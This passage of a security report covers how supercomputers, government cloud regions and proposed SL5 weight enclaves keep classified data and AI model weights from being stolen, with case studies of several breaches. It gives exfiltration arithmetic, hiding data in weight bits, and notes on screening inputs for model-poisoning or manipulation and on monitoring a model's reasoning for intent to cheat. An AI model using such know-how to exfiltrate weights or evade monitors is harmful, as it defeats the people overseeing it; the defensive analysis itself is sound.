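| Periods processing (Dark Storm) | Almost everything except storage, in turn | Memory, firmware and connections | A skipped step | The accrediting official, who must accept the procedure |
| Software partition (CITADEL) | One machine, at the same time | Each server, before and after a job | A flaw in shared software | The laboratory's security chief and an outside accreditor |

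### Separate machines at Livermore

El Capitan and Tuolumne stand side by side, but El Capitan is on a classified network that Tuolumne's users cannot reach. A spy with an account on Tuolumne would need an accomplice, or a mistake by the staff, to get anything from El Capitan.

The two machines still have a lot in common. Livermore Computing's user guide, *Using El Capitan Systems*, covers both of them and four related machines, and it warns that some of their system software is not yet in general release. A backdoor in a supplier's update could therefore reach both machines even if no cable connects them. That might be enough for sabotage, though a thief would still need a way to get the data out.

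The main cost is inflexibility. If civilian demand doubles, Livermore can't lend scientists part of El Capitan for a month.

### Venado's one-way move

Venado spent a year on open science, but Los Alamos had always planned to move it to the secure network, an associate director says in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado’s Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025). El Capitan also started outside the classified network. Livermore officials expected it to join in mid-March 2025, Salem reported in *Wrap up* (2024). *El Capitan System Readiness* (Bertsch and LeGendre, 2025) summarizes the work behind a milestone certifying that the machine was ready for the classified environment.

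Moving a machine from an unclassified network to a classified one is fairly safe because unclassified data left on its drives does no harm there. The danger is that an earlier user has left malicious code behind. Staff can reduce this risk by reloading all software and firmware from trusted copies before connecting the machine.

Moving a machine back to civilian work is much harder. Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico ran ASCI Red, once the world's fastest supercomputer, until 2005. *The Sandia HPC Story* (Ballance, 2008) records that it was then "reduced to rubble for security reasons". Scientists who use a machine like Venado in its first year should therefore plan to finish their work elsewhere.

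### Red Storm's switch cabinets

Red Storm, ASCI Red's successor at Sandia, could be switched repeatedly between classified and unclassified work. Its processors sat between two service sections, one on a classified network and the other on an unclassified one. Twenty cabinets of switches connected each block of processors to one section or the other. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Red Storm*, staff could give the whole machine to either side, but normally gave three-quarters to one and a quarter to the other. With 12,960 processors, that meant 9,720 and 3,240.

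Sandia designed Red Storm so that almost nothing had to be erased from the processors when they switched between classified and unclassified work. The processing cabinets contained no hard drives, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia-designed supercomputer ranked world’s most efficient in two of six categories*. Ballance adds that no component that switched sides had non-volatile memory that the classified side could write to. Each side also had its own disks, login servers and archive (Ballance, Noe and colleagues, 2005, *Red Storm Infrastructure*). Switching took roughly an hour, and the service sections kept running throughout.

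This design would be harder to repeat with AI hardware. A modern server has small permanent memory chips in its network cards and remote-management controllers, and possibly on its GPU boards. The site would have to write-protect or check every one, because a single overlooked chip could carry an encryption key from the classified side to the civilian side.

Red Storm also shows why a government might want a switchable machine. In early 2008, Sandia dedicated it for a few weeks to a secret mission, so other users presumably had to wait. The mission was so secret that the staff learned its purpose only months later. *Dark Storm* (Noe, Ballance and colleagues, 2010) explains that the calculations helped the US Navy shoot down a disabled satellite.

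### Periods processing and the cost of switching

Periods processing means using one machine for different classification levels at different times, with cleaning in between. Red Storm's switches are an elaborate version in which part of the machine can keep working. On an ordinary cluster, everything stops while staff do roughly the following:

1. Stop the jobs and save their results to storage reserved for that level.
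2. Disconnect that storage and secure it.
3. Turn off the power so that working memory clears.
4. Check the firmware or reload it from a trusted copy.
5. Start the machine from the other side's system disks, connect its storage and network, and test everything before letting users in.

The general NIST catalog includes a control for such changeovers but lets each organization set the procedure. The accrediting official therefore has to judge whether that procedure is good enough for the particular hardware.

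Sandia used a similar approach for Dark Storm, a high-security configuration of Red Storm for new national security customers. Each customer could have a separate file system, which staff would connect only during that customer's turn. The machine served one project at a time, even if that left processors idle. Noe and colleagues valued protecting the customers' information above making full use of the machine.

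The time lost to changeovers is easy to calculate for a 30-day month, which has 720 hours:

share of the month lost = number of changeovers × hours per changeover ÷ 720

Two 24-hour changeovers, one to classified work and one back, cost 48 hours, or 6.7% of the month. The table gives other cases.

| Length of each changeover | Two a month | Eight a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour (about what Red Storm needed) | 0.3% | 1.1% |
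| 8 hours | 2.2% | 8.9% |
| 24 hours | 6.7% | 26.7% |

At a site with 100,000 GPUs, a 6.7% loss is 4.8 million GPU hours a month, more than three times the largest award in Britain's AI Open Access call. Civilian users also lose the time the military uses. If the military takes the machine for a week each month, that week and the two changeovers leave 21 days for civilian work, so a training run that needs 90 days of computation would take about 129 days.

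### Oak Ridge's software partition

Oak Ridge National Laboratory uses software to divide its Frontier supercomputer so that protected and ordinary projects can run at the same time. CITADEL, the framework that does this, grew out of a project to analyze veterans' health records. It now also covers data under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which restrict exports of military technology. Because CITADEL is for sensitive unclassified data, it does not show that a software partition is strong enough for classified data.

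In OLCF's *Scalable Protected Infrastructure (SPI)*, the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) describes how it isolates protected work on its Frontier supercomputer. A researcher connects from an approved internet address to a separate login server, using a username that works for only one project. When the researcher submits a job, Frontier reboots the job's servers into a configuration that can reach only a protected file system called Arx. The servers reboot again after the job ends.

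Nothing inside the partition can connect to the internet, which causes problems for researchers whose software downloads other software as it installs. OLCF may give them a folder that they can write to from the ordinary side of Frontier but only read from the protected side. They can use it to bring code in but not to take data out. Results leave through dedicated transfer servers. Fuson (2023), in *Scalable Protected Infrastructure (SPI)*, notes that the protected side has no long-term storage, so projects eventually have to move their results elsewhere.

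OLCF's *NCCS Introduces CITADEL Security Framework* (2021) reports that the laboratory's chief information security officer approved CITADEL after months of evaluation and an attack exercise by security professionals. CITADEL also received third-party accreditation.

The partition is still weak where the two sides share systems or hardware. The same management system presumably reboots servers for both sides, so whoever controls it could connect a server to the wrong file system. A reboot also may not remove malicious firmware from a GPU.

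### The four zones of a supercomputer

NIST Special Publication 800-223, *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), gives a more systematic way to look for such weaknesses. It divides a supercomputer into four zones, and the table applies its analysis to Red Storm and CITADEL.

| Zone | What it does | A risk when users share it | Red Storm | CITADEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
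| Access | Lets users log in and transfer data | Stolen logins, or users seeing one another's commands | Separate login servers and networks | Separate login servers |
| Computing | Runs the jobs | Data left behind in memory or GPUs | Shared in turn, with a restart | Shared, with reboots |
| Data storage | Holds input and results | A rogue computer that connects to the file system can control all its data | Separate disks | Separate file system |
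| Management | Schedules jobs and configures servers | A compromised scheduler can act on any user's behalf | A management network that staff can separate | Separate job queues, but probably shared management |

The management zone may be the most dangerous to share. Guo and colleagues warn that, on some systems, administrator rights on one computing server can amount to administrator rights on all of them. They strongly recommend using separate physical networks for management, computing and user access, and cleaning servers between jobs. Cleaning can include resetting GPUs, checking firmware and rebooting.

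They also recommend encrypting files separately for each user or group, so that even an administrator has no key. This protects stored files, but an administrator who controls the servers might still be able to copy the data while a job is using it.

Special Publication 800-234 (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026) turns this analysis into a list of controls. It starts from the moderate baseline in NIST's general catalog and adapts 60 controls to supercomputers, which is why NIST calls it an overlay. NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Working Group* dates the final version to May 4, 2026.

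The overlay would suit an open-science machine like Tuolumne better than one that alternates between civilian and secret work. The draft *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025) acknowledged that a machine with several tenants might need its own overlay. The draft adapted none of the personnel controls, and the only physical controls it adapted concerned emergency power and water damage. The remaining controls still apply as written in the general catalog, but they give an operator no specific help with, for example, screening administrators who serve both military and civilian users.

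### Why data moves up more easily than down

Some data still has to move between separate networks. A weapons laboratory may want new open-source software on its classified side, and its scientists may want to publish unclassified results calculated there. A cross-domain solution is an approved device that passes checked data between networks of different classification. The NSA keeps a list of products that have passed its tests, but the officials responsible for the connected networks must approve each installation.

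When data moves up to a more highly classified network, the main danger is malicious code, since the sender isn't revealing any secrets. Sites can block the return path with a data diode, typically an optical link with only a transmitter on the lower side and only a receiver on the higher side. Malicious code that gets in can't use that link to send anything back. The receiver can't confirm that a file arrived either, so the sender may transmit it twice or add codes that let the receiver detect missing pieces.

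Before data moves to a lower classification level, someone has to confirm that it contains nothing classified. This is manageable for a temperature reading in a fixed format, because a filter can reject anything that isn't a number within the expected range. A document is harder to check because it may contain hidden text or an old draft, so a person usually has to review it as well.

A large AI model is close to the worst case. A reviewer can't read a trillion numbers and see what they mean, and an insider could hide documents among them. Changing only the last binary digit of each number would provide:

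1 trillion parameters × 1 bit = 1 trillion bits = 125 gigabytes

A filter could scramble or remove the last digits of every weight, which would destroy documents hidden there. The model would probably still work almost as well, since developers often round weights much more coarsely than this to save memory. The filter would not remove anything the model had learned.

It makes sense to do as much work as possible at the lower classification level. Sandia tested Dark Storm in an unclassified setting first, so staff in New Mexico could send huge log files to analysts in Europe overnight and get suggestions back by the next working day. An AI developer could likewise debug its training software on an unclassified machine before moving it to a classified one.

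The Genesis Mission will make the problem more common. The Department of Energy wants AI agents to do scientific work on both open and classified systems. An agent on the classified side could receive public data through a diode within seconds, but each question it sent to the open side would need to be checked first, because the question might reveal a secret.

### Are weights trained on classified data classified?

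The case for classifying such weights starts with the rules on derivative classification, under which classified information stays classified when somebody paraphrases it or puts it into a new form. Language models can memorize passages from their training data, and users can sometimes extract those passages with the right prompt. The weights of a model trained on classified weapons reports may therefore count as a new form of those reports.

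A skeptic could reply that the weights are not a copy of the training data. Most of what a fine-tuned model has learned may come from public text, and a small amount of classified material may leave no recoverable facts. Classifying the whole model would also prevent uncleared researchers from using its useful and harmless abilities.

The disagreement depends on whether somebody who has the weights could recover a secret from them. Testers can show that a model reveals classified information, but no number of failed attempts proves that it can't. Guo and Tomlinson make a similar point about sensitive data in general, attributing the problem to how hard these models are to interpret. An official who has to sign a declassification decision will probably refuse without such proof. The cautious approach is to treat the weights, checkpoints and training logs as at least as sensitive as the most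 highly classified training data.

Using a model on classified questions is different because ordinary use does not change the weights. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) runs OpenAI's o3 model on Venado, and OpenAI can keep using its own copy elsewhere. The copy on Venado will probably never leave, because it has been on classified storage. Saved prompts and answers may also be classified.

Two methods could limit how much of a model becomes classified. Staff can keep classified data out of the model's weights by storing it in a database that the model searches when it answers a question. Or they can freeze the original weights and store everything learned from classified data in a small separate file, often called an adapter. Only the adapter and the outputs produced with it would then need the higher classification. Neither method helps if developers want to include classified data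 from the start of a frontier training run, since every later version of the model would be built on that data.

A model trained only on unclassified data may still be classified. It could combine public facts into a weapon design that the government considers Restricted Data, which is classified automatically, without an official decision. The developer might then discover that it has been keeping classified information on an ordinary commercial cluster.

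### Stolen logins in Europe in May 2020

On May 11, 2020, the University of Edinburgh closed ARCHER, Britain's national academic supercomputer, after attackers compromised its login servers. Within days, centers in Stuttgart, Munich, Lugano and Jülich, which now hosts the JUPITER supercomputer, also restricted access because of security incidents.

The attackers used stolen credentials for SSH, the standard way to log in to a remote research computer. Many scientists use the same credentials at more than one center. The security team of EGI, a federation of European research computing centers, found that an attacker was moving from one victim to the next this way. In at least one set of intrusions, the attackers used the machines to mine cryptocurrency, sometimes only at night to avoid notice. It isn't clear whether one group was behind all the incidents or whether some of the attackers wanted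 research data.

ARCHER stayed closed for more than a week while its operators replaced every user's password and keys. A precautionary shutdown of a shared machine could harm a training run as much as the intrusion.

Some of CITADEL's rules would have made this kind of attack harder. Users need a code from a physical token as well as a key, so an attacker could not log in with a stolen key alone. An attacker in another country would also probably be connecting from an unapproved address. But an attacker who had taken over a computer at an approved university could pass the address check and might be able to hijack a session after its owner had logged in.

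### The reported theft from Tianjin

A much larger breach may have occurred at China's National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin, which serves more than 6,000 clients, including defense agencies. In February 2026, an account called FlamingChina posted samples of what it described as a huge collection of stolen data. Yee reports in *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China's supercomputers* that the samples appeared to include documents marked "secret" in Chinese and drawings of bombs and missiles. CNN could not verify where the data came from, but several experts who examined the samples thought they were genuine.

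The evidence for how the theft happened is weaker. Someone claiming responsibility told a security researcher that they had entered through a compromised virtual private network (a service that lets users connect from outside) and copied 10 petabytes over about six months. SOFX's *FlamingChina Spent Six Months Inside China’s Military Supercomputer Before Anyone Noticed* (2026) adds that the center's computers shared credentials and that its internal network had no divisions. It credits both details to CNN and the researcher, but Yee mentions neither.

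If the claimed figures are right, the center was losing about 55 terabytes a day, or roughly five gigabits per second. At that rate, the attacker could have taken two terabytes of model weights in under an hour. The attacker reportedly spread the transfers over many servers so that none stood out.

If the defense files had been on a separate machine with no outside connection, a login to an open service would not have been enough to reach them. But Dakota Cary, a consultant at the security company SentinelOne, told CNN that most of the center's clients would have little reason to maintain their own supercomputers. Governments that want to give many small defense projects access to expensive AI hardware will face the same pressure to put those projects on a shared machine.

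## Government cloud regions

A government that can't afford a separate supercomputer for every small project can rent part of a commercial cloud. The cloud company owns the machines and employs the administrators, so the government has to vet both. American agencies do this through several approvals: FedRAMP for federal data in general, impact levels for the Pentagon, and separate intelligence approvals for Top Secret data.

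### FedRAMP's new classes

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) assesses a cloud service once so that each agency doesn't have to assess it from scratch. Since 2011, it has relied on an approach now called Rev5, which takes its controls from NIST's general catalog. The Moderate baseline is for data whose loss would do serious harm, and the High baseline is for data whose loss could be catastrophic.

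FedRAMP is replacing these labels with four certification classes, A to D, according to its *Changelog* (2026). The consultancy Elevate Consult matches Moderate to Class C and High to Class D, and says a company can get Class D only through an agency. A newer approach called 20x, which relies more on automated evidence, will eventually replace Rev5. FedRAMP will accept no new Rev5 certifications after June 11, 2027, and existing ones will last until at least the end of 2028.

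The new FedRAMP rules also require quarterly reports and give companies as little as 15 minutes to report some security incidents, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). The rules took effect in July 2026 for new 20x certifications and will apply to the rest from January 2027. A warning within 15 minutes could give a customer time to stop an export of model weights, but only if the cloud company has noticed the intrusion.

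An agency still has to decide whether a certified service is safe enough for its own data, and the certificate does not oblige the agency to use it.

### The Pentagon's impact levels

The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the Pentagon's network, adds its own requirements to FedRAMP's. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) sets out impact levels 2, 4, 5 and 6. The agency has since revised the guide, most recently on June 30, 2026, and InfusionPoints' *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026) describes the new staffing rules. The table combines information from both documents on the impact levels. "US persons" here means citizens, nationals and permanent residents.

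| Level | Data | Separation from other customers | Company staff | Network | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP Moderate (Class C) | Federal data whose loss would do serious harm | Software separation is enough | Screening according to the job | Usually the internet | FedRAMP certifies, and each agency authorizes its own use |
| FedRAMP High (Class D) | Unclassified data whose loss could be catastrophic | Software separation is enough | Screening according to the job | Usually the internet | An agency sponsors certification, and each agency authorizes its own use |
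| IL2 | Public and low-sensitivity data | May share with anyone | Basic investigation, no citizenship rule | Internet | FedRAMP Moderate is enough, if the user's official accepts the risk |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information | Strong software separation | US persons with a Tier 3 investigation | For most Pentagon users, a private link to its unclassified network | DISA, then the user's official |
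| IL5 | More sensitive unclassified data, including national security systems | Physical separation from customers outside the federal government | US persons with a Tier 3 investigation | Same as IL4 | DISA, then the user's official |
| IL6 | Up to Secret | Dedicated infrastructure in an approved facility | US citizens eligible for Secret access, or higher for some jobs | The Pentagon's Secret network | DISA and the agency that oversees contractor security, then the user's official |
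| Top Secret regions | Top Secret, often with compartments | Dedicated infrastructure | US citizens with Top Secret clearances | Classified networks | Intelligence or defense officials, outside DISA's guide |

Tier 3 is the background investigation used for a Secret clearance, though passing it does not by itself grant access to classified information. The 2025 guide allowed a lighter check for many jobs at IL4 and IL5. The new version treats all company staff with access to the systems as administrators, so the Tier 3 requirement could extend to support engineers and outside vendors. InfusionPoints, which sells compliance services, argues that the Pentagon should phase in the requirement because companies can't control how long investigations take.

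DISA approves individual cloud services, not whole companies. If a company runs its software on a second company's cloud in a third company's building, the relevant requirements apply to all three. A change of ownership also triggers a review, and the Pentagon wants six months' notice of the change.

A military area inside a commercial data center can count as "virtually on-premises", meaning it is treated as if it were on Defense Department property. The area needs a dedicated military network and separate management systems. The equipment can sit in a cage, a room, or at minimum locked cabinets with fixed sides. Entry requires a token or a biometric check, and the building's owner must monitor the space from outside with cameras and an intrusion alarm. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) strongly recommends motion sensors and cameras inside but does not require them. The Army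 could use such an arrangement for its share of a leased data center, but the protection would not extend to the rest of the building.

### GovCloud and air-gapped regions

Amazon Web Services has two GovCloud regions, both in the United States, and opened the first in 2011. Amazon staffs them with US citizens and restricts accounts to customers who pass a screening process. These restrictions help agencies and defense contractors comply with export controls. Customers can still reach both regions over the internet.

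Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 5 (IL5)* lists Azure Government regions in Arizona, Texas and Virginia with IL5 approval, and two more reserved for the Pentagon. DISA warns that commercial or federal cloud services outside the Pentagon's private clouds can still be reached from the internet, even with IL4 or IL5 approval and a private link to a military network. A spy with a stolen login may therefore be able to reach an AWS GovCloud account from abroad, unless the customer has blocked such connections.

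Secret and Top Secret regions are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to the internet. Technology Magazine's *Why Amazon is Committing $50bn to Federal AI Infrastructure* describes Amazon's Top Secret-East, launched in 2014, as the first air-gapped commercial cloud accredited for classified work. Amazon added a Secret region in 2017.

An air gap stops an outsider from logging in with a stolen password. But DISA expects an IL6 service to be an exact or close copy of the cloud provider's commercial one, so a malicious update could reach both, just as one could reach both El Capitan and Tuolumne.

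### Amazon's expansion and the models inside

In November 2025, Amazon announced that it would spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing for US government customers. It planned to break ground in 2026 and add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity across its GovCloud, Secret and Top Secret regions. Assuming each AI chip uses two kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, that would power about 650,000 chips. The EU's planned gigafactories would each have more than 100,000 chips.

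Customers could not combine all those chips for one training run, because a cluster can't span the air gap between a Secret region and GovCloud. Idle Secret machines also can't run public work without the cleaning required for any move to a lower classification. Even so, a third of the total would be enough for a very large run if Amazon put it in one place.

Amazon's plan covers training AI models as well as using them. Intelligence Community News' *Amazon to invest up to $50B to expand AI for government* lists Amazon's Nova models, Anthropic's Claude, Amazon and Nvidia chips, and a service for training and customizing models.

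The supplier of a classified model can change quickly. By September 2026, the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Officials also described early deployments of frontier models tuned for military use. OpenAI's o3 runs on Venado, which is a government machine, not a cloud region.

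Better-known deployments are on the unclassified side. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that the Pentagon's general-purpose AI site added Grok and ChatGPT on August 31. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, notes that the OpenAI product went through months of security testing and is approved only for unclassified work. A model's presence on that site therefore doesn't mean it also runs in a Secret region.

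Removing a model creates a security problem for its developer because copies of the weights may remain on classified drives and in backups that the developer's uncleared staff can't inspect. DISA's rules on leaving a cloud service require the cloud provider to return the military customer's data and then make it irretrievable. A developer that wants proof that its weights have been destroyed would probably need to require it in the contract.

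### The stolen Microsoft signing key

In May 2023, the Chinese state-affiliated group Storm-0558 began reading email in Microsoft's cloud. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts that investigated major breaches for the US government, published its report on the intrusion in April 2024.

When someone logs in to a cloud service, the service typically issues a token, a digital pass that saves them from re-entering their password for every request. The service signs the token with a secret key, and a server, such as a mail server, checks the signature. Anyone who has the key can forge a token for another person's account without knowing the password.

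Storm-0558 had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts. It should not have worked for government or business email, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let the mail system accept it for both. The Board found that Microsoft had meant to retire the key in 2021. Microsoft replaced these keys by hand until the process caused an outage, and it had no alarm for keys that were too old.

Industrial Cyber's *CSRB reports Microsoft Exchange breach by Storm-0558, urges security reforms* describes a breach that affected 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. The intruders took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The accounts were unclassified, but a commerce secretary's email could reveal a lot about plans for export controls.

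According to Global Relay's *CSRB says Microsoft security culture ‘inadequate’ after US government systems breached*, the State Department noticed the intrusion on June 15, before Microsoft did, and told the company. The department's analysts had written their own alert using a detailed mail log that Microsoft then sold only with a more expensive license. A customer with the basic license could have had the same intruder in its mail without any record of it.

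Nobody has established how the group got the key. Microsoft suggested in September 2023 that the key had leaked into a file recording a software crash, but corrected this in March 2024 because it had not found such a file. The security company Duo reports that the operation may go back to 2021, when the same group compromised a device. If so, the attackers had at least two years to find a use for what they had stolen.

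The Board judged the intrusion preventable and called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate". Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress in June 2024 that the company accepted responsibility for every problem in the report. Microsoft extended the detailed logs to more customers and moved its signing keys into tamper-resistant hardware that replaces them automatically.

The approvals in the table apply to particular services, but this key came from the consumer side of the business. An assessor who looked only at a government email service could easily have missed it. An AI developer should therefore ask which keys can open its account, including any held by other parts of the cloud company. An IL6 region would have given better protection, because an attacker on the internet could not have presented a forged token to it.

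### Engineers in China and their digital escorts

Microsoft also used engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems for nearly a decade, as ProPublica revealed in July 2025. The systems held IL4 and IL5 data, including material that directly supports military operations. The Pentagon's rules barred foreign persons from access to such data, so Microsoft hired Americans with clearances, whom it called "digital escorts," to type the engineers' commands.

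A repair worked like this:

1. An engineer in China took on a support request.
2. An escort in the United States joined the engineer on a video call.
3. The engineer briefly described the job and sent the commands.
4. The escort copied the commands into the Pentagon's system.

The escorts often could not tell what the commands did. One contractor advertised the job at $18 an hour and required a Secret clearance, but listed technical skills only as preferred. Its team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of interactions a month with engineers in China. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one escort said. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, agreed that an escort would not recognize a malicious script with a harmless name, but thought the engineers could disrupt only a limited range of systems.

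Microsoft used escorts largely because of cost. Indy Crowley, the Microsoft manager who presented the idea to the government, said Pentagon officials had suggested hiring Americans to do the maintenance directly, but he thought this would make the cloud too expensive. NIST already advised in its maintenance guidance that escorts should be technically qualified, and several people who worked on the program said they had warned Microsoft about the gap in skills. In 2024, a former contractor took his concerns to a Pentagon hotline. DISA's inspector general interviewed him, closed the case and referred it to the agency's managers.

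ProPublica found no evidence that any of the engineers had attacked the Pentagon. Microsoft said that its foreign staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems, that escorts received training, and that it also used automated code reviews and an internal approval process. Those measures may have stopped some harmful commands, but they would not have stopped an engineer from learning how the systems worked and passing that on. Chinese law gives the authorities wide powers to demand such help.

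Microsoft also said it had told the government about the escorts. But a security plan it submitted to the Pentagon did not mention foreign engineers or its operations in China, according to a copy ProPublica obtained. John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer under President Biden, said he had not known about the practice and probably should have.

Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Pentagon systems within days of the first article. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that foreign engineers "from any country" should never maintain or access the department's systems, and in August the Pentagon announced an investigation. Microsoft also confirmed that a similar arrangement had existed in its Government Community Cloud, which serves civilian agencies.

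The rule that followed in September was looser than Hegseth's statement. It allowed escorted workers from "non-adversarial countries" but required escorts to understand the technology they were supervising. Companies also had to log the commands, along with the identity and country of origin of both the worker and the escort. According to InfusionPoints, the June 2026 guide is stricter. It allows escorts to accompany cleaners or delivery drivers who have not had a background investigation, but anyone who connects remotely, runs commands or gives technical support must meet the personnel requirements themselves.

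At an AI site, the supplier's engineers may be the only people who can fix the cluster's management software during a training run, so their escorts would need similar skills and pay.

### France's SecNumCloud

France's equivalent for sensitive government data, SecNumCloud, puts more emphasis on who controls the company. The national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, awards the qualification. Since 2022, a provider has had to be based in the EU, and non-EU shareholders can't hold more than 24% individually or 39% together. These rules are meant to keep foreign courts and governments from compelling the company to hand over data.

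A provider qualified under SecNumCloud can still use American technology. S3NS, a company controlled by the French defense group Thales, obtained the qualification in December 2025 for a service based on Google's cloud. SecNumCloud also lets providers give customer support from outside the EU if they list the permitted operations and supervise them from inside the EU. This arrangement could have the same weakness as digital escorts if the supervisor knows less than the engineer.

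SecNumCloud is closer to FedRAMP High or IL5 than to IL6, because it is not a clearance system and does not by itself permit classified work. American rules do not give a US company's services the protection from US courts that SecNumCloud offers, which is one reason a French ministry might prefer a SecNumCloud service even if a US service had stronger guards.

### What the certificates miss for training

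A private developer can't simply rent an IL5 or IL6 region to train its next commercial model. Only federal users and their contractors are eligible, and DISA says the service is primarily for fulfilling the contract. A commercial model may therefore have one copy in a Secret (IL6) region and another in the ordinary data center where the developer trained it. A thief would presumably try to steal the weights from the ordinary data center.

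Even a government training run would find gaps in the rules. DISA's guide protects the military customer's information, and has detailed procedures for a spill of classified data, such as destroying the encryption key. The Foundation for American Innovation found that the common security standards, including the NIST catalog that FedRAMP and the impact levels build on, do not treat weights, checkpoints and training runs as critical assets in their own right. It identified several other mismatches:

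- Most standards concentrate on traffic entering and leaving a network. In a training cluster, far more data moves between the chips, where there may be nowhere to inspect it.
- An attacker who takes over the management system could affect the whole cluster, as on a supercomputer.
- Monitoring tools designed for offices may be too slow for this traffic, and operators may hesitate to isolate a suspicious server because stopping the run wastes expensive computing time.

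The impact levels also leave availability largely to the contract. At IL6, DISA sets high requirements for confidentiality and integrity but lets the customer specify how much downtime it can accept. A cloud service can therefore get approval with an availability rating that is fine for documents but poor for a three-month training run.

The Foundation for American Innovation recommends starting with NIST's high-impact controls and adding rules for AI clusters, which is similar to the SL5 draft's plan to build on IL6. IL6 has features a frontier developer would want, such as dedicated machines, a closed management network and cleared staff. But its approval process only checks whether a service meets a list of controls. To protect weights that a foreign state might spend years trying to steal, the developer would also need skilled testers to attack the whole system, including the supplier's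 support desk and old keys.

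## Limiting what can leave the site

A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, but most of what a training site needs to send out is small, such as answers, test scores and log entries. The operator can therefore cap outgoing traffic at a rate that is ample for text but much too slow for weights. The cap slows down even a thief whom vetting and monitoring have missed.

### How long a theft takes

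The fastest possible theft over a network depends on two numbers:

time to steal in seconds = size of the weights in bits ÷ permitted bits per second

A thief could copy a 2-terabyte model (16 trillion bits) in about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but would need 185 days at 1 megabit per second.

The thief can shorten this by compressing the weights first. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, and rounding it to four bits makes the file a quarter of the size, usually with some loss of quality. The table shows both cases and how much plain English text each limit allows, at six bytes per word.

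| Outbound limit | 2 terabytes | Compressed fourfold | Words of text per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes | 208 million |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 11 hours | 2.1 million |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days | 21,000 |
| 100 kilobits per second | 5 years | 15 months | 2,100 |

A site limited to 1 megabit per second could still send enough text to keep 5,000 people reading around the clock, so researchers who only need to see results would hardly notice the limit.

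A developer can also choose how long a theft should take and set the limit to match. Making a compressed copy of the model take two years to steal would require a limit of about 63 kilobits per second, which still allows 1,300 words per second. Two years may be longer than necessary, because a stolen model loses much of its value once better ones are available.

The limit has to cover all the site's outgoing links together. Ten links at 1 megabit per second each would cut the 185 days to 18.5. A thief can also pause copying and resume later, as long as the checkpoint stays on the system. Deleting old checkpoints promptly would force the thief to start again with a newer one.

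A cap on outgoing data is much less useful at a data center that serves the public. If a million people use a model at once and each receives ten words per second, the site needs 480 megabits per second for the replies. At that rate, somebody could copy the 2-terabyte model in about nine hours. Thiergart and colleagues accept that their design works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. Their main use case is a company whose models do AI research internally, which requires sending out far less data.

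### Weight enclaves

The SL5 draft describes two layers of isolation. The outer layer is a network for developing, training and internally using protected models, and it is air-gapped like the Secret and Top Secret cloud regions. The inner layer consists of weight enclaves, which contain every system that reads the weights directly. Each enclave must be in one physical facility, such as a single building, and enclaves at different sites are not allowed to connect directly.

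Staff and programs in the wider network can send requests to an enclave and receive answers, but hardware limits how fast data can leave. An administrator, or an attacker with the administrator's password, could raise a software limit within seconds. To get around a hardware limit, a thief would have to alter the equipment or connect another cable, which the two-person rule and physical inspections might reveal.

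Thiergart and colleagues leave each developer to calculate a numerical limit from the size of its model and the attackers it expects, and they list the right threshold as an open question. A fixed number would soon go out of date as models grow or shrink. But without one, an inspector has nothing to check the site against, and a developer could raise the limit whenever it became inconvenient. A lease could address both problems by specifying the minimum time it must take to steal the model, such as one year for a compressed copy, and requiring the operator to test this regularly.

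The draft suggests several ways to work within a tight limit:

- moving systems that need a lot of data into the enclave
- combining results and sending out only the summary
- removing a model's written reasoning from its answers before they leave
- sending out a plan for an experiment and letting a less capable model in the wider network carry it out

Removing the reasoning could make it harder for staff to notice when a model intends to cheat, so the monitoring software would need to read the reasoning inside the enclave before anything removes it.

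The site also needs data from outside. Under the draft, this data first goes to a physically separate staging area, where software screens it for material designed to corrupt a model or manipulate it into leaking secrets, and people review what the software flags. These checks resemble those in a cross-domain solution. Thiergart and colleagues concede that no current method reliably detects such material when a skilled attacker has prepared it.

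A typical AI data center works very differently. In the design that Guo and Tomlinson use as their reference, storage systems may share models with external parties. Even a developer that adopts the SL5 design will eventually have to move a finished model to the data centers that serve its customers.

### Encryptors and couriers

The wider SL5 network can extend to other sites, including researchers' offices. The draft requires every link that leaves a site to pass through two encryptors in series, made by different manufacturers. The second encrypts the output of the first, so if a spy finds a flaw in one product, the other should still protect the data. The NSA calls this the "Rule of Two". The protection would be weaker if both products used the same faulty chip or the same software library.

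Government agencies and their contractors can use encryptors that the NSA has certified to a higher standard, known as Type 1. Thiergart and colleagues say these may be preferable, so a developer working with a government might get better protection for its links than it could buy alone.

They are not sure that any long-distance link can withstand a hostile state, even with several encryptors. A network whose cables cross public land is also air-gapped only in a loose sense. An attacker who defeated both encryptors could reach the wider network, where researchers keep their code and experiments. The enclave's outbound limit would still slow the theft of weights.

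Encryptors of this kind should fail closed, meaning that a broken one blocks all traffic instead of letting it through unencrypted. With two in series, a fault in either cuts the link. The draft leaves open how to provide backups.

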